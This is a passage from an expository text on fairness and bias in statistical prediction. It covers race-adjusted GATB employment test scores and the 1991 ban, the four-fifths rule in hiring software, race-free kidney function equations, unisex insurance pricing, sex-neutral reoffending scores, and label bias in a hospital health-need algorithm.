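The panel's own calculation, in the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, gave a similar answer. It assumed a gap of 0.9 standard deviations between the groups' average scores, a correlation of 0.2 between score and performance within each group, and a pool that was 30% minority. If agencies referred the top 20% of majority applicants, they would refer only 4% of minority applicants using unadjusted scores, but 20% using adjusted scores. The adjustment lowered the correlation between score and performance across the whole pool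 from 0.22 to 0.20. The panel called a drop like that trivial for an employer hiring one applicant in three, but thought it would matter much more to an employer with ten or twenty good candidates for each job.

Referring people at random from everyone above a minimum score, as many agencies had done before, was race-neutral but did worse. It cut the correlation to 0.13 or less and still left minority applicants well behind. Even Gottfredson accepts that if an agency insists on racial parity, ranking within groups damages prediction least. This agrees with the theorem from the lending example, because ranking within groups is a way of using a separate cutoff for each group.

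### Whether the test predicted equally well for both groups

The figure of 0.3 depends on a given score meaning the same thing in both groups. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* tests this using 72 studies of particular jobs, with about 18,000 workers in total. The average correlation between scores and performance was 0.19 for white and other nonminority workers and 0.12 for Black workers. The panel then fitted one prediction equation to all the workers in each study. In the median study, this equation overstated Black workers' performance by 0.05 standard deviations for low scorers, 0.13 for average scorers and 0.18 for high scorers.

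So the unadjusted scores already tended to favour Black applicants slightly, and the adjustment added to that error. When the panel allowed for this, the adjustment reduced the correlation from 0.23 to 0.18, a loss of about 20% instead of 10%. Gottfredson attributes most of the overstatement of Black applicants' performance to random error in the test, which flattens the line relating scores to performance, so that it predicts too high a performance for a lower-scoring group.

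The GATB studies mostly measured performance by supervisors' ratings, though, and supervisors may favour their own race. The panel cited a 1985 review of 74 studies in which white supervisors rated the average white worker above 64% of Black workers, and Black supervisors rated the average Black worker above 67% of white workers. If most supervisors in the GATB studies were white, their ratings may have understated how well Black workers performed, which would be label bias. But a second review, of 53 studies, found that racial gaps were about as large on objective measures, such as units produced and absences, as on ratings, so supervisor bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

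### The panel's case for keeping the adjustment

Although the panel found that the test did not understate Black applicants' performance, it recommended that agencies keep adjusting the scores. Its argument was about who is harmed by a weak test's errors. It illustrated this with 136 working carpenters, using arbitrary pass marks for the test and the supervisor's rating.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
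|---|---|---|
| Passed the test, good at the job | 60 | 8 |
| Passed the test, poor at the job | 9 | 5 |
| Failed the test, good at the job | 11 | 8 |
| Failed the test, poor at the job | 11 | 24 |

The test would have rejected 15% of the good white carpenters and 50% of the good Black carpenters. But half of the white carpenters who failed it were good at the job, compared with a quarter of the Black carpenters who failed. The test is therefore unfair to Black carpenters by the first comparison and too lenient towards them by the second. The panel recognised this conflict 27 years before Kleinberg and colleagues proved their version of it for risk scores.

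The panel gave more weight to the first comparison, which concerns the true positive rate, and worked out the adjustment that would equalise it. Suppose again that the groups are one standard deviation apart on the test and that the correlation is 0.3, so they are 0.3 apart in average performance. A worker from the lower group who performs as well as one from the higher group is 0.3 standard deviations further above their own group's average. This should raise their test score by only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. That leaves a gap of 0.91 between the scores of two equally good workers, so 0.91 must be added to the lower group's scores. In general the adjustment is (1 − r²) times the gap, where r is the correlation, so it ranges from the whole gap for a useless test to zero for a perfect one.

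Gottfredson objected that a score can meet this standard only if it is statistically biased in favour of the lower-scoring group. This is true whenever the test is imperfect and the groups differ. Gottfredson also pointed out that low scorers of every race suffer from the test's errors, while the adjustment mostly helps high-scoring minority applicants, because agencies refer the highest scorers first. This seems to me the better objection, since the people helped are often not the people whose treatment justified the policy.

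The panel wanted to stop employers from mistaking the adjusted score for a forecast. Its *Central Recommendations* proposed reporting two numbers: the applicant's percentile within their group, labelled as such, and their chance of being an above-average worker, calculated without regard to group. For example, someone in the middle of their own group has a 40% chance if Black, 44% if Hispanic and 50% if neither. The agency could have used the first number to choose whom to refer, and the employer would still have had an unbiased prediction. The panel also suggested studying a plan to refer everyone who qualified under either the adjusted or the unadjusted ranking, so that no white applicant would lose a referral.

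### The ban

In 1986 the Justice Department objected that the adjustment discriminated against white applicants, and the Employment Service agreed to stop expanding the system until the panel reported. Some employers told the panel that the objection shocked them, because they had understood that the system would protect them from lawsuits.

Congress banned score adjustments while the Labor Department was still considering 1,523 public comments on a plan to suspend the test. According to Gottfredson, the sponsors of a civil rights bill were struggling to deny that it would impose quotas, and they accepted the ban to help their case. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 makes it unlawful to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Labor Department told agencies to stop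 adjusting scores immediately but let them keep using the test.

The ban covers both methods in the lending example, altered scores and separate thresholds. It left disparate impact claims in place, and the same Act set out to clarify them. An employer could still be sued over a test with a large racial gap, but it could no longer correct the gap by adjusting scores or thresholds by race, so it had to change what the test measured.

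### How the estimated price of diversity changed

Personnel psychologists call the resulting problem the validity-diversity trade-off, where validity is the correlation between a selection method and job performance. For decades they regarded cognitive ability tests as the best single predictor of performance. Average scores on these tests also differ widely between racial groups, and giving the tests less weight to reduce the disparity in hiring seemed to make predictions of performance much less accurate.

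Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that the field had overestimated how well selection methods, especially cognitive tests, predict job performance. Researchers can measure performance only among people who have been hired. If the employer selected on the test, those workers' scores fall in a narrow range, which weakens the correlation between scores and performance, so researchers adjust the correlation upward. But many studies test existing employees who were chosen some other way, and their range of scores is hardly narrowed. Sackett and colleagues argued that applying one large correction to every study had inflated the results. They estimated the correlation for cognitive tests at 0.31, down from the standard figure of 0.51. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions,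 ranked first, at 0.42.

The benefit of selecting from the top down is roughly proportional to validity, so the revision cuts the estimated value of a cognitive test by about two fifths. It also shrinks the bias from adjusting scores. With a gap of one standard deviation, adjustment would overstate performance by 0.51 standard deviations on the old estimate and 0.31 on the new one. Critics had accused the 1989 panel of making the GATB look weak, and Gottfredson cited a 1994 paper by Sackett to support the charge. Yet the 2022 estimate by Sackett and colleagues is almost the same as the panel's. Other psychologists think Sackett and colleagues went too far in dropping the correction for most studies.

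Berry, Lievens and colleagues, in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* (2024), then examined what employers would lose by leaving out cognitive tests. They combined the revised validities of six common methods, including interviews, biographical questionnaires and tests of conscientiousness, with the racial gap on each. Dropping the cognitive test generally changed the combination's validity little or not at all and substantially reduced the disparity in selection. Removing the disparity entirely still required some loss of validity, so an overestimate explains most, but not all, of the supposed trade-off in this choice.

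### The four-fifths rule and hiring software

Software vendors now face the same constraint when they build models to screen applicants. They usually aim to meet a rule of thumb from federal guidelines on employee selection. Williams and Smith (2025) explain in *Striving for fairness in assessment* that an assessor divides each group's selection rate by that of a reference group, often the majority, and treats a result below 80% as a sign of adverse impact. If an employer accepts 50% of white applicants, it must accept at least 40% of Black applicants to pass. An employer that fails can still defend its selection method as related to the job.

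The rule permits only a small gap in average scores. When the higher group's selection rate is 50%, the averages can differ by at most 0.25 standard deviations, and when it is 10%, by at most 0.12. The GATB's gap of one standard deviation would fail the rule by a wide margin, since at the 50% rate the lower group's selection rate would be 32% of the higher group's.

Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, examined what 18 vendors disclosed about their assessments. A common approach was to train a model, test it for adverse impact, remove inputs that contributed to that impact and retrain it. The vendors disclosed little that would let an outsider check the results. *Invisible Filters* (2025), a paper on language models in hiring, says the review found that claims about reducing bias often lacked evidence and rested on vague definitions.

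One vendor, pymetrics, did let outside researchers audit its process. It scored applicants on short computer games and promised employers that its models would meet the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes how the company compared selection rates across groups, took the lowest ratio between any two, and retrained the model if that ratio was too low. The auditors found that the process worked as the company claimed, but they were not fully independent. A later paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), had eight authors, four of whom worked at pymetrics. The audit examined fairness and did not establish how well the games predicted job performance.

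A vendor can remove an input without scoring anyone differently because of their race, but doing so can still add statistical bias. Suppose two equal-sized groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations in average performance, and a vendor removes inputs until the model gives both the same average score. The model then overstates the lower-performing group's average by 0.15 standard deviations and understates the other's by the same amount. It is less clear whether the law treats this as altering test results by race, since the vendor uses race to choose the model but not to score applicants. Raghavan and colleagues note that such techniques create difficulties for antidiscrimination law.

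An early attempt at the same idea involved paper tests. After the Golden Rule Insurance Company sued, Illinois agreed to build its licensing exams for insurance agents from questions with small racial gaps wherever it could. The National Academies panel reported that this narrowed the overall gap only modestly. The questions with the smallest gaps tend to be very easy or very hard, so they provide little information about any test taker. The panel expected the method to make the exam a worse predictor for both races.

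Neither the vendor review nor the pymetrics audit measured how much validity a test loses when it is tuned to the four-fifths rule, but the earlier example gives a rough lower limit for a single test. To fill 66 jobs from the two groups of 100 and meet the rule with the smallest possible change, the employer would hire 36 people from the higher group and 30 from the other, a ratio of 83%. With separate cutoffs, the method that loses the least, it would lose about 7% of the test's value, compared with 11% for full equality. A vendor using the same test could not do better if it were barred from using race in the scores. A vendor that found new inputs might lose nothing, just as the lender lost nothing when it used rent records.

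A model tuned on past applicants may also fail the rule on new ones. The Employment Service had this problem with its national tables, because the racial gap varied widely from job to job. Passing the rule at the screening stage also doesn't determine who gets hired. If managers look for the same qualities the software measured before it was tuned, they may reject many of the candidates the tuning let through. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) treats it as an open question whether hiring algorithms can be less biased than older methods, and which kinds can.

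## Formulas that leave out race or sex: kidney function, insurance and reoffending

The 1991 ban stopped US employers from using race to adjust test scores. Many people want to go further and take race and sex out of formulas, so that any two people who match on everything else get the same score. Leaving a trait out can bias a score as much as adjusting for it can. If the outcome differs between groups even among people who match on the other inputs, a formula that ignores the group will give scores that are too high on average for one group and too low for the other.

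### How the error divides

Suppose an insurer covers men and women of the same age who drive the same car, and pays an average of 600 euros a year in claims for each man and 400 for each woman. If the insurer ignores sex and has equal numbers of men and women, its best prediction for everyone is 500, which is 100 too low for the men and 100 too high for the women. If 80% of its customers are men, the best prediction is 560, which is 40 too low for the men and 160 too high for the women.

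In general, let d be the difference in average outcome between group 1 and group 0 among people who match on the other inputs, and let p be group 1's share of those people. The most accurate formula that ignores the group predicts group 0's average plus pd. The errors are therefore:

error for group 0 = +pd

error for group 1 = −(1 − p)d

The two errors always differ by d, whatever the groups' relative sizes, and the smaller group has the larger error. The errors cancel when weighted by group size, so checking only the overall average won't reveal them.

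The errors shrink if the other inputs partly reveal the group, as a choice of car might reveal a driver's sex. In that case p varies from person to person, and the formula recovers some of the difference between the groups. The errors also shrink if the designer finds a new input that explains why the groups differ, because that makes d smaller.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes how risk scores that ignore race can lead doctors to screen too many White patients and too few Asian patients, which harms people in both groups. Adding race to the model usually corrects the error.

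### Why kidney equations included race

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. They express it in millilitres, scaled to a standard body size. A rate that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease. Measuring the rate directly requires injecting a tracer and taking blood samples over several hours, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

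Creatinine also depends on muscle mass, diet and other things unrelated to the kidneys. In the studies behind the US equations, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured filtration rate. An equation without race would have understated their kidney function, so the equations multiplied Black patients' estimates by a fixed coefficient. The first widely used equation, from 1999, raised them by 21%, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026). The equation's developers justified this by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average, which Obayemi and colleagues reject as an unsupported misconception. The 2009 equation that later became standard raised the estimates by 16%.

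For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation estimates a filtration rate of 62 if he is Black and 54 if he is not. The same blood test can therefore lead to a diagnosis of kidney disease for a non-Black man but not for a Black man. The equation that replaced it in 2021 gives 58 for both.

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology formed a task force to reconsider the use of race in estimating kidney function. The task force spent ten months comparing the options on six criteria, including accuracy, ease of adoption and consequences for care, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists. It then recommended that every US laboratory switch to the new equation immediately.

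### What removing race did to the estimates

The task force relied mainly on *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021), which refitted the 2009 equation to its original data, from 8,254 people, but left out race. It then tested the old and new equations on 4,050 other people whose filtration rates had been measured directly. The table gives the median error in each group and the share of estimates within 30% of the measured rate.

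| Equation | Error, Black participants | Error, other participants | Within 30%, Black and other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% and 89.5% |
| The same, race coefficient deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% and 89.5% |
| Creatinine, refitted without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% and 86.5% |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, with race (2012) | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 88.6% and 92.4% |
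| Creatinine and cystatin C, refitted without race (2021) | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% and 90.8% |
| Cystatin C alone, without race (2012) | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 84.6% and 88.9% |

Some hospitals had already deleted the race coefficient without changing the rest of the equation, which put the whole error on Black patients. Refitting the equation spreads the error over both groups, much as the formula above predicts. Switching from the 2009 equation to the refitted one lowered the typical estimate by 7.3 for Black participants and raised it by 3.4 for the others, a split of 68 to 32. That is close to the makeup of the data used to fit the equation, in which 68.5% of participants were not Black and 31.5% were. When Inker and colleagues varied the Black share of those data from zero to 100%, each group's error changed, but the difference between the two errors did not.

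Only about 13% of US adults are Black. By the same rule, an equation fitted to a sample with that mix would be about 5.6 too low for Black patients and 1.9 too high for everyone else. Including so many Black participants therefore made the error smaller for Black patients and larger for everyone else.

The new creatinine equation is about as far off for Black participants as the old one, but in the opposite direction. For other participants, the error grew from 0.5 to 3.9. The gap between the groups' errors more than doubled, from 3.2 to 7.6, and changed direction. The gap is more reliable than either group's error because the studies measured filtration in different ways. When Inker and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the old equation was right on average for Black participants and too low for the others, but the gap stayed the same.

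For a single patient, these biases are small compared with the ordinary scatter of the estimates. About one estimate in eight is off by more than 30%, whether or not the equation includes race. The new equation also made errors this large about equally common in both groups.

### A second blood marker

Almost all cells make the protein cystatin C, and the kidneys clear it from the blood. Unlike creatinine, it does not depend on muscle or diet. In an earlier equation that Inker's group fitted to both markers, the race coefficient was 8%, half as large as with creatinine alone, so leaving race out loses less accuracy. Adding cystatin C to a creatinine equation without race reduces the typical error from 3.6 to 0.1 for Black patients and from 3.9 to 2.9 for others, and brings more estimates in both groups within 30% of the true value.

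Cystatin C adds information, like the rent records in the lending example, but it does not remove the whole problem. The two-marker equation still has a larger gap between groups without race (3.0) than with it (1.9). Cystatin C also has its own sources of error, including smoking, inflammation, obesity and steroid treatment, and few laboratories measured it routinely in 2021.

The systematic review *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes work by Hsu and colleagues in which removing race from the creatinine equations caused systematic misclassification, even after they allowed for other known influences on creatinine. In equations that used cystatin C, including race made no difference to accuracy.

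### More diagnoses for some, fewer for others

Inker and colleagues projected that the new creatinine equation would add about 600,000 Black adults to the US count of people with chronic kidney disease and remove about 3.2 million other adults. *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* (Oliver, Nee and colleagues, 2024) applied both equations to the records of 1.5 million adults in the US military health system. The number with moderate to severe disease rose by 58% among Black adults, from 4,147 to 6,556, and fell by 30% among everyone else, from 27,596 to 19,213.

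Estimates of the change vary widely. A study at the University of Washington found a 23% rise among Black adults, and a national projection found 11%. Oliver and colleagues think different definitions explain part of the variation. The national study also counted people with protein in their urine, whose diagnosis does not depend on the equation. Both other studies accepted a single blood test, whereas the military study required a low rate for 90 days.

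We can't tell from these counts who was diagnosed correctly, because the records contain estimates of kidney function rather than measurements. Under the old equation, Black adults in the military system appeared to have less kidney disease than others (1.5% against 2.3%), although Black Americans have a much higher risk of kidney failure. This is only a weak reason to suspect the old equation, because the percentages are not adjusted for differences in health or age.

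The new equation is harder to justify in Europe. Many European databases do not record race, so European laboratories already used the 2009 equation without the race coefficient. According to *Impact of switching from the CKD-EPI2009 to the EKFC equation*, the 2021 version is less accurate than the 2009 one for people who are not Black, who make up most of Europe's population. Adopting it would give them an error that comes from the racial mix of an American sample. Up to 29% of the patients studied in *When equations disagree* no longer met the criteria for kidney disease under the 2021 equation, which could delay their treatment.

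A study of 21,617 adults in Amsterdam, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, found much less disruption. Diagnoses rose modestly among people of African ancestry, and overall classification barely changed. The participants were all 70 or younger, and the study also used protein in the urine to diagnose kidney disease, so the choice of equation probably affected fewer diagnoses. The 2024 international guideline encourages each region to use the validated equation that fits it best, as *Changing from the CKD-EPI to the EKFC creatinine equation* explains.

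### Drug doses

Doctors also use the estimate to decide who can safely take drugs that the kidneys clear. An estimate that is too low can keep a patient from getting a useful treatment. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (Costa e Silva, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reviews two analyses of people who had taken part in early cancer trials. In the first, deleting the coefficient from the 2009 equation raised the number of Black patients who would lose a drug or need a different dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. In the second, switching to the 2021 equation raised Black patients' odds of being ineligible for cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, by 48% and lowered other patients' odds by 27%.

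Neither analysis included measured filtration rates, so cisplatin might have harmed some of the Black patients who would lose it. Cancer care also has larger sources of error than race. In a Brazilian study of patients with solid tumours, the new creatinine equation typically gave estimates 10 too high. Muscle loss, which is common in cancer, lowers creatinine and makes the kidneys look healthier than they are. Adding cystatin C cut the error to 4. Costa e Silva and colleagues suggest using cystatin C or measuring the rate directly when a Black patient's estimate is close to a cutoff.

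Most patients are not close to a treatment cutoff. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (Rungkitwattanakul, Evans and colleagues, 2025) compared equations with and without the race coefficient for 300 Black patients at a diabetes clinic in Washington, D.C. Without it, the average estimate of kidney function fell from 82 to 75, but the share of patients ineligible for metformin, the standard first drug for type 2 diabetes, rose only from 8.02% to 8.36%, a difference of one person.

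### Time on the transplant waiting list

In the US, a patient can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated filtration rate falls to 20 or when they start dialysis. Under the 2009 equation, a Black patient's estimate reached 20 only when the same blood test result would have put anyone else at 17. The national transplant network stopped hospitals from using race-based estimates in July 2022. From January 2023, it made them search old records for Black patients who would have qualified sooner without the coefficient and credit those patients with the lost time. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* sets out this policy.

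By June 2025 hospitals had credited 21,119 candidates with extra waiting time, with a median credit of 1.7 years, according to a study by Khazanchi and colleagues (summarised in HealthDay, 2026). The average wait is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so 1.7 years can move someone a long way up the list. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, then declined slowly. If all the extra kidneys would otherwise have gone to other candidates, the rate among those candidates would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000, but the study found no significant change.

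At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found 274 Black patients whom the network had identified as candidates for a credit. Only 109 received one, gaining 2.7 years on average. Another 104 could not benefit because they had no suitable laboratory result on file. Often, their available tests dated from after they had started dialysis.

Obayemi and colleagues treat the old estimates as false and the new ones as a correction. Tests by Inker and colleagues suggest that the old equation overestimated kidney function in Black patients and that the new one underestimates it by a similar amount. If so, the credits make up for a real delay but may be too large. This is uncertain for people with failing kidneys, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants in those tests had a measured filtration rate below 30.

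### Was it right to remove race?

Supporters of removing race argue that it is a social category and a poor guide to biology. A yes-or-no coefficient makes the same adjustment for all Black patients, whatever their ancestry, build or diet. This is a good reason to look for a better input, but a crude input can still reduce error on average. The creatinine equation's errors differ more between groups when race is left out than when it is included.

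Their argument about delay is stronger. Black Americans already had more kidney failure and less access to transplants, and the coefficient meant their kidneys had to be worse before they qualified for help. Someone who gives special weight to that harm might reasonably accept an estimate that is slightly too low for Black patients. Opponents on the task force saw removing the coefficient as an unscientific concession to campaigners. They could also cite new errors for both groups, since some Black patients would lose access to a drug and some other patients would have their kidney disease diagnosed later.

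Doctors use the same estimate of kidney function for all these decisions, so whoever chooses the equation cannot choose the direction of the error separately for each one. An estimate that is too low helps a patient who needs a transplant but can hurt the same patient if they need chemotherapy. Wider use of cystatin C would make the choice of equation matter much less.

### Unisex insurance in Europe

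In insurance, lawmakers knew that sex, the trait they wanted left out, predicted risk. A 2004 EU directive aimed at equal premiums for men and women but let member states exempt insurers when accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk, according to *CJEU*, a case summary by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of the exemption. On 1 March 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled the exemption invalid from 21 December 2012. The exemption had covered only differences backed by accurate data, so the ruling made insurers set prices that departed from predictions they could support with that data.

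Before the rule, men under 30 could pay twice as much for car insurance as women of the same age, InsureReinsure reported at the time. The law firm CMS, in *Insurance*, expected women to pay more for car insurance and men to receive smaller annuities. An annuity turns savings into an income for life, and insurers had paid men more per year because men die younger on average. The rule therefore shifts money from women to men in car insurance and from men to women in annuities.

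An early report on actual prices was less favorable. Schanze's *Injustice by Generalization* cites a January 2013 German newspaper article, headlined "More expensive for all", about a study of the new unisex insurance rates. Averaging men's and women's prices cannot by itself make insurance more expensive for everyone, because it raises one group's price and lowers the other's.

Customers leaving could explain part of it. In the example with equal numbers of men and women, suppose a quarter of the women cancel when their premium rises from 400 to 500 euros. The average claim among the remaining customers is then 514 euros, so the insurer has to raise the price again. But men would still pay less than the 600 they paid before. Both sexes would pay more only if insurers added something else, such as a margin for uncertainty about their mix of customers. The article appeared three weeks after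 the rule took effect, which is too soon to tell a temporary margin from a lasting cost.

An insurer that leaves sex out of its prices can make them more accurate by measuring risk more directly, for instance by recording how far and how fast each customer drives. It can also still use sex to predict claims when it sets its reserves, so that only the premium departs from the best prediction.

### Reoffending scores that ignore sex

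Women generally reoffend less often than men with similar records. Suppose 80% of defendants with a certain record are men, and 50% of the men and 35% of the women reoffend. A score that ignores sex gives everyone a risk of 47%, which is 3 points too low for the men and 12 points too high for the women. A court that detains anyone above 40% would detain all the women, although their true risk is below the cutoff.

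Researchers have found errors in this direction in several real tools. The calibration checks on the Broward scores showed them in COMPAS. Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp found that the score US federal probation officers use predicts arrests well for both sexes but overestimates women's likelihood of reoffending, according to a summary in Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*. *Comparing meters to yards*, which covers 241,596 young people in ten US states, reports that tools described as gender-neutral often place girls in a higher risk category than they should.

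The size of the error depends on the tool. Two papers examined the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score, using Kentucky data. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) describes its scale for violent crime as harsher on women. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) finds that men reoffended more often than women with the same score on that scale, but treats the rates as close enough to call the score calibrated.

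Where the error is large, including sex in the model usually removes it, which benefits women. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* warns that ignoring sex can lead to jail for women who are much less likely to reoffend than their scores suggest. It also notes that people may find using sex in a score unacceptable even where it is legal. A man and a woman with identical records would get different scores, and the man could be jailed when the woman would not be.

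The same reasoning is harder to apply to race. In the Kentucky data, Black defendants had slightly higher rates of recorded violent reoffending than white defendants with the same score, so adding race would tend to raise Black defendants' scores. But the records count arrests, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, adding race would make the score predict arrests better but crime worse. Similarly, if police are more lenient with women, part of the recorded gap between men and women is label bias, and a score that includes sex would understate women's true risk.

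## A health-need score that predicted cost: a correction that removed bias

If arrests misstate who commits crime, a court usually has no better record to check them against. A large US hospital did have records of how ill its patients were, which could be used to check the score it relied on to find patients who needed extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed from these records that the score predicted costs well but understated how ill Black patients were. The developer then removed most of the bias by changing what the model predicted, without using race.

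### What the score decided

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial scores to help choose who gets a place. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for enrolment, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

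The model used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict how much a patient's care would cost the next year. Cost was a reasonable stand-in for need because sicker people generally receive more care, insurers record what they pay, and the programme partly aimed to save money. The Society of Actuaries also compared ten of the most widely used models by how well they predicted cost.

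But a patient's costs depend on the care they receive as well as on how ill they are. People with little money can struggle to reach a clinic or find childcare, even if they have insurance, as everyone in this study did. Trust also affects how much care patients receive. In one trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Between patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was still $1,144.

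### Right about cost and wrong about illness

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. On average, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses (1.90 versus 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more. The table compares patients with the same score.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
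| Chronic illnesses at the cutoff for automatic enrolment | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to calibrated as a prediction of cost. Black patients cost 3% to 4% more than white patients with the same score, so if anything it slightly understated their costs. But at the enrolment cutoff, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. The difference in long-term blood sugar alone implies a difference of about 30% in death rates.

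A score calibrated for cost has to produce this gap. If two groups cost the same at a given score but doctors spend less per illness on one of them, that group must have more illnesses, so a more accurate model of cost would not have helped. At the cutoff, the figures imply that doctors spent about 21% less per illness on Black patients.

Doctors corrected very little of this bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

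### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the hospital's own data, using the same method and excluding race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, among those held out from training.

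| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic illnesses instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for 41% more of the illness than the group selected by total cost, but 27% less of the cost. A hospital that only wanted to find its most expensive patients would therefore lose accuracy by switching. But these programmes mainly work by preventing emergencies, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care. So even for a hospital that wants to save money, avoidable cost is a better target than total cost, and using it raised the share of Black patients by half.

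The study's best-known figure, which is much larger, comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That increase is too high as a forecast of what a better model would do, so the retrained models are a better guide. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict, and it never brought in sicker white patients from below the cutoff.

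The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and counted 48,772 more active chronic illnesses among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then replaced the cost target with an index that combined cost and health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same inputs and training process and did not need a fairness constraint or a separate cutoff for each race.

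### Label bias in general

Let Y be the outcome that matters and Y* the recorded target, measured in the same units. A model's statistical bias for group g then has two parts:

E(S | g) − E(Y | g) = [E(S | g) − E(Y* | g)] + [E(Y* | g) − E(Y | g)]

The first bracket is the model's error in predicting its own target, and the second is the label bias. Testing the model only against its recorded target will miss the label bias. For the hospital's score, the prediction error was small and the label bias was large and negative for Black patients. Raising Black patients' scores would therefore have made the model worse at predicting cost but better at predicting illness.

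The targets of many models could have this problem. Obermeyer and colleagues mention hiring models that predict supervisors' ratings, and credit scores that predict outcomes related to income.

### When fairer models are also more accurate

Suppose two groups of 100 job applicants each contain 50 qualified people, but managers have recorded 20 of the qualified people in the second group as unqualified. A model that selects only the people recorded as qualified, 50 from the first group and 30 from the second, matches the records perfectly but misses 20 qualified applicants. A model that correctly selects all 100 qualified people appears to make 20 mistakes when checked against the records.

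*Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) tested this idea with simulated data, to keep both the true labels and a biased copy. The researchers generated some datasets from scratch. For others, they took the Broward County records, treated recorded reoffending as the truth, and added label bias. In the main tests, they made the true outcome equally common in both groups. They compared an ordinary model with three that pushed the groups' selection rates closer together.

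When Wick and colleagues judged the models against the biased labels, the fairer ones sometimes looked less accurate. Against the true labels, the fairer models were more accurate than the ordinary one, and the difference grew as the label bias increased. The researchers acknowledge that this can look circular, because they assumed the groups were equal and then found that treating them equally helped. But equal treatment did not guarantee better accuracy, since a model that selects people at random also has equal selection rates and is useless for prediction.

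They also ran the Broward test without making the groups equal. In that version, enforcing equal selection rates lowered accuracy until they had added enough label bias to outweigh the real difference between the groups, after which it raised accuracy.

Fair models can also overcorrect. In another test, Wick and colleagues made positive cases from the protected group rarer in the training sample than in the population. Two of the fair models balanced selection rates between groups on this skewed sample and favoured the protected group as a result. The third balanced them on a large, representative, unlabelled sample, and its selection rates stayed nearly equal.

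### Conditions for recovering the best classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a fairness constraint can sometimes completely undo the damage from biased records. In their model, the records for group A are accurate. The records for group B list some qualified people as unqualified, and may leave out some people. A learner sees only these records and looks for the classifier that makes the fewest errors on them while having the same true positive rate on the records for both groups.

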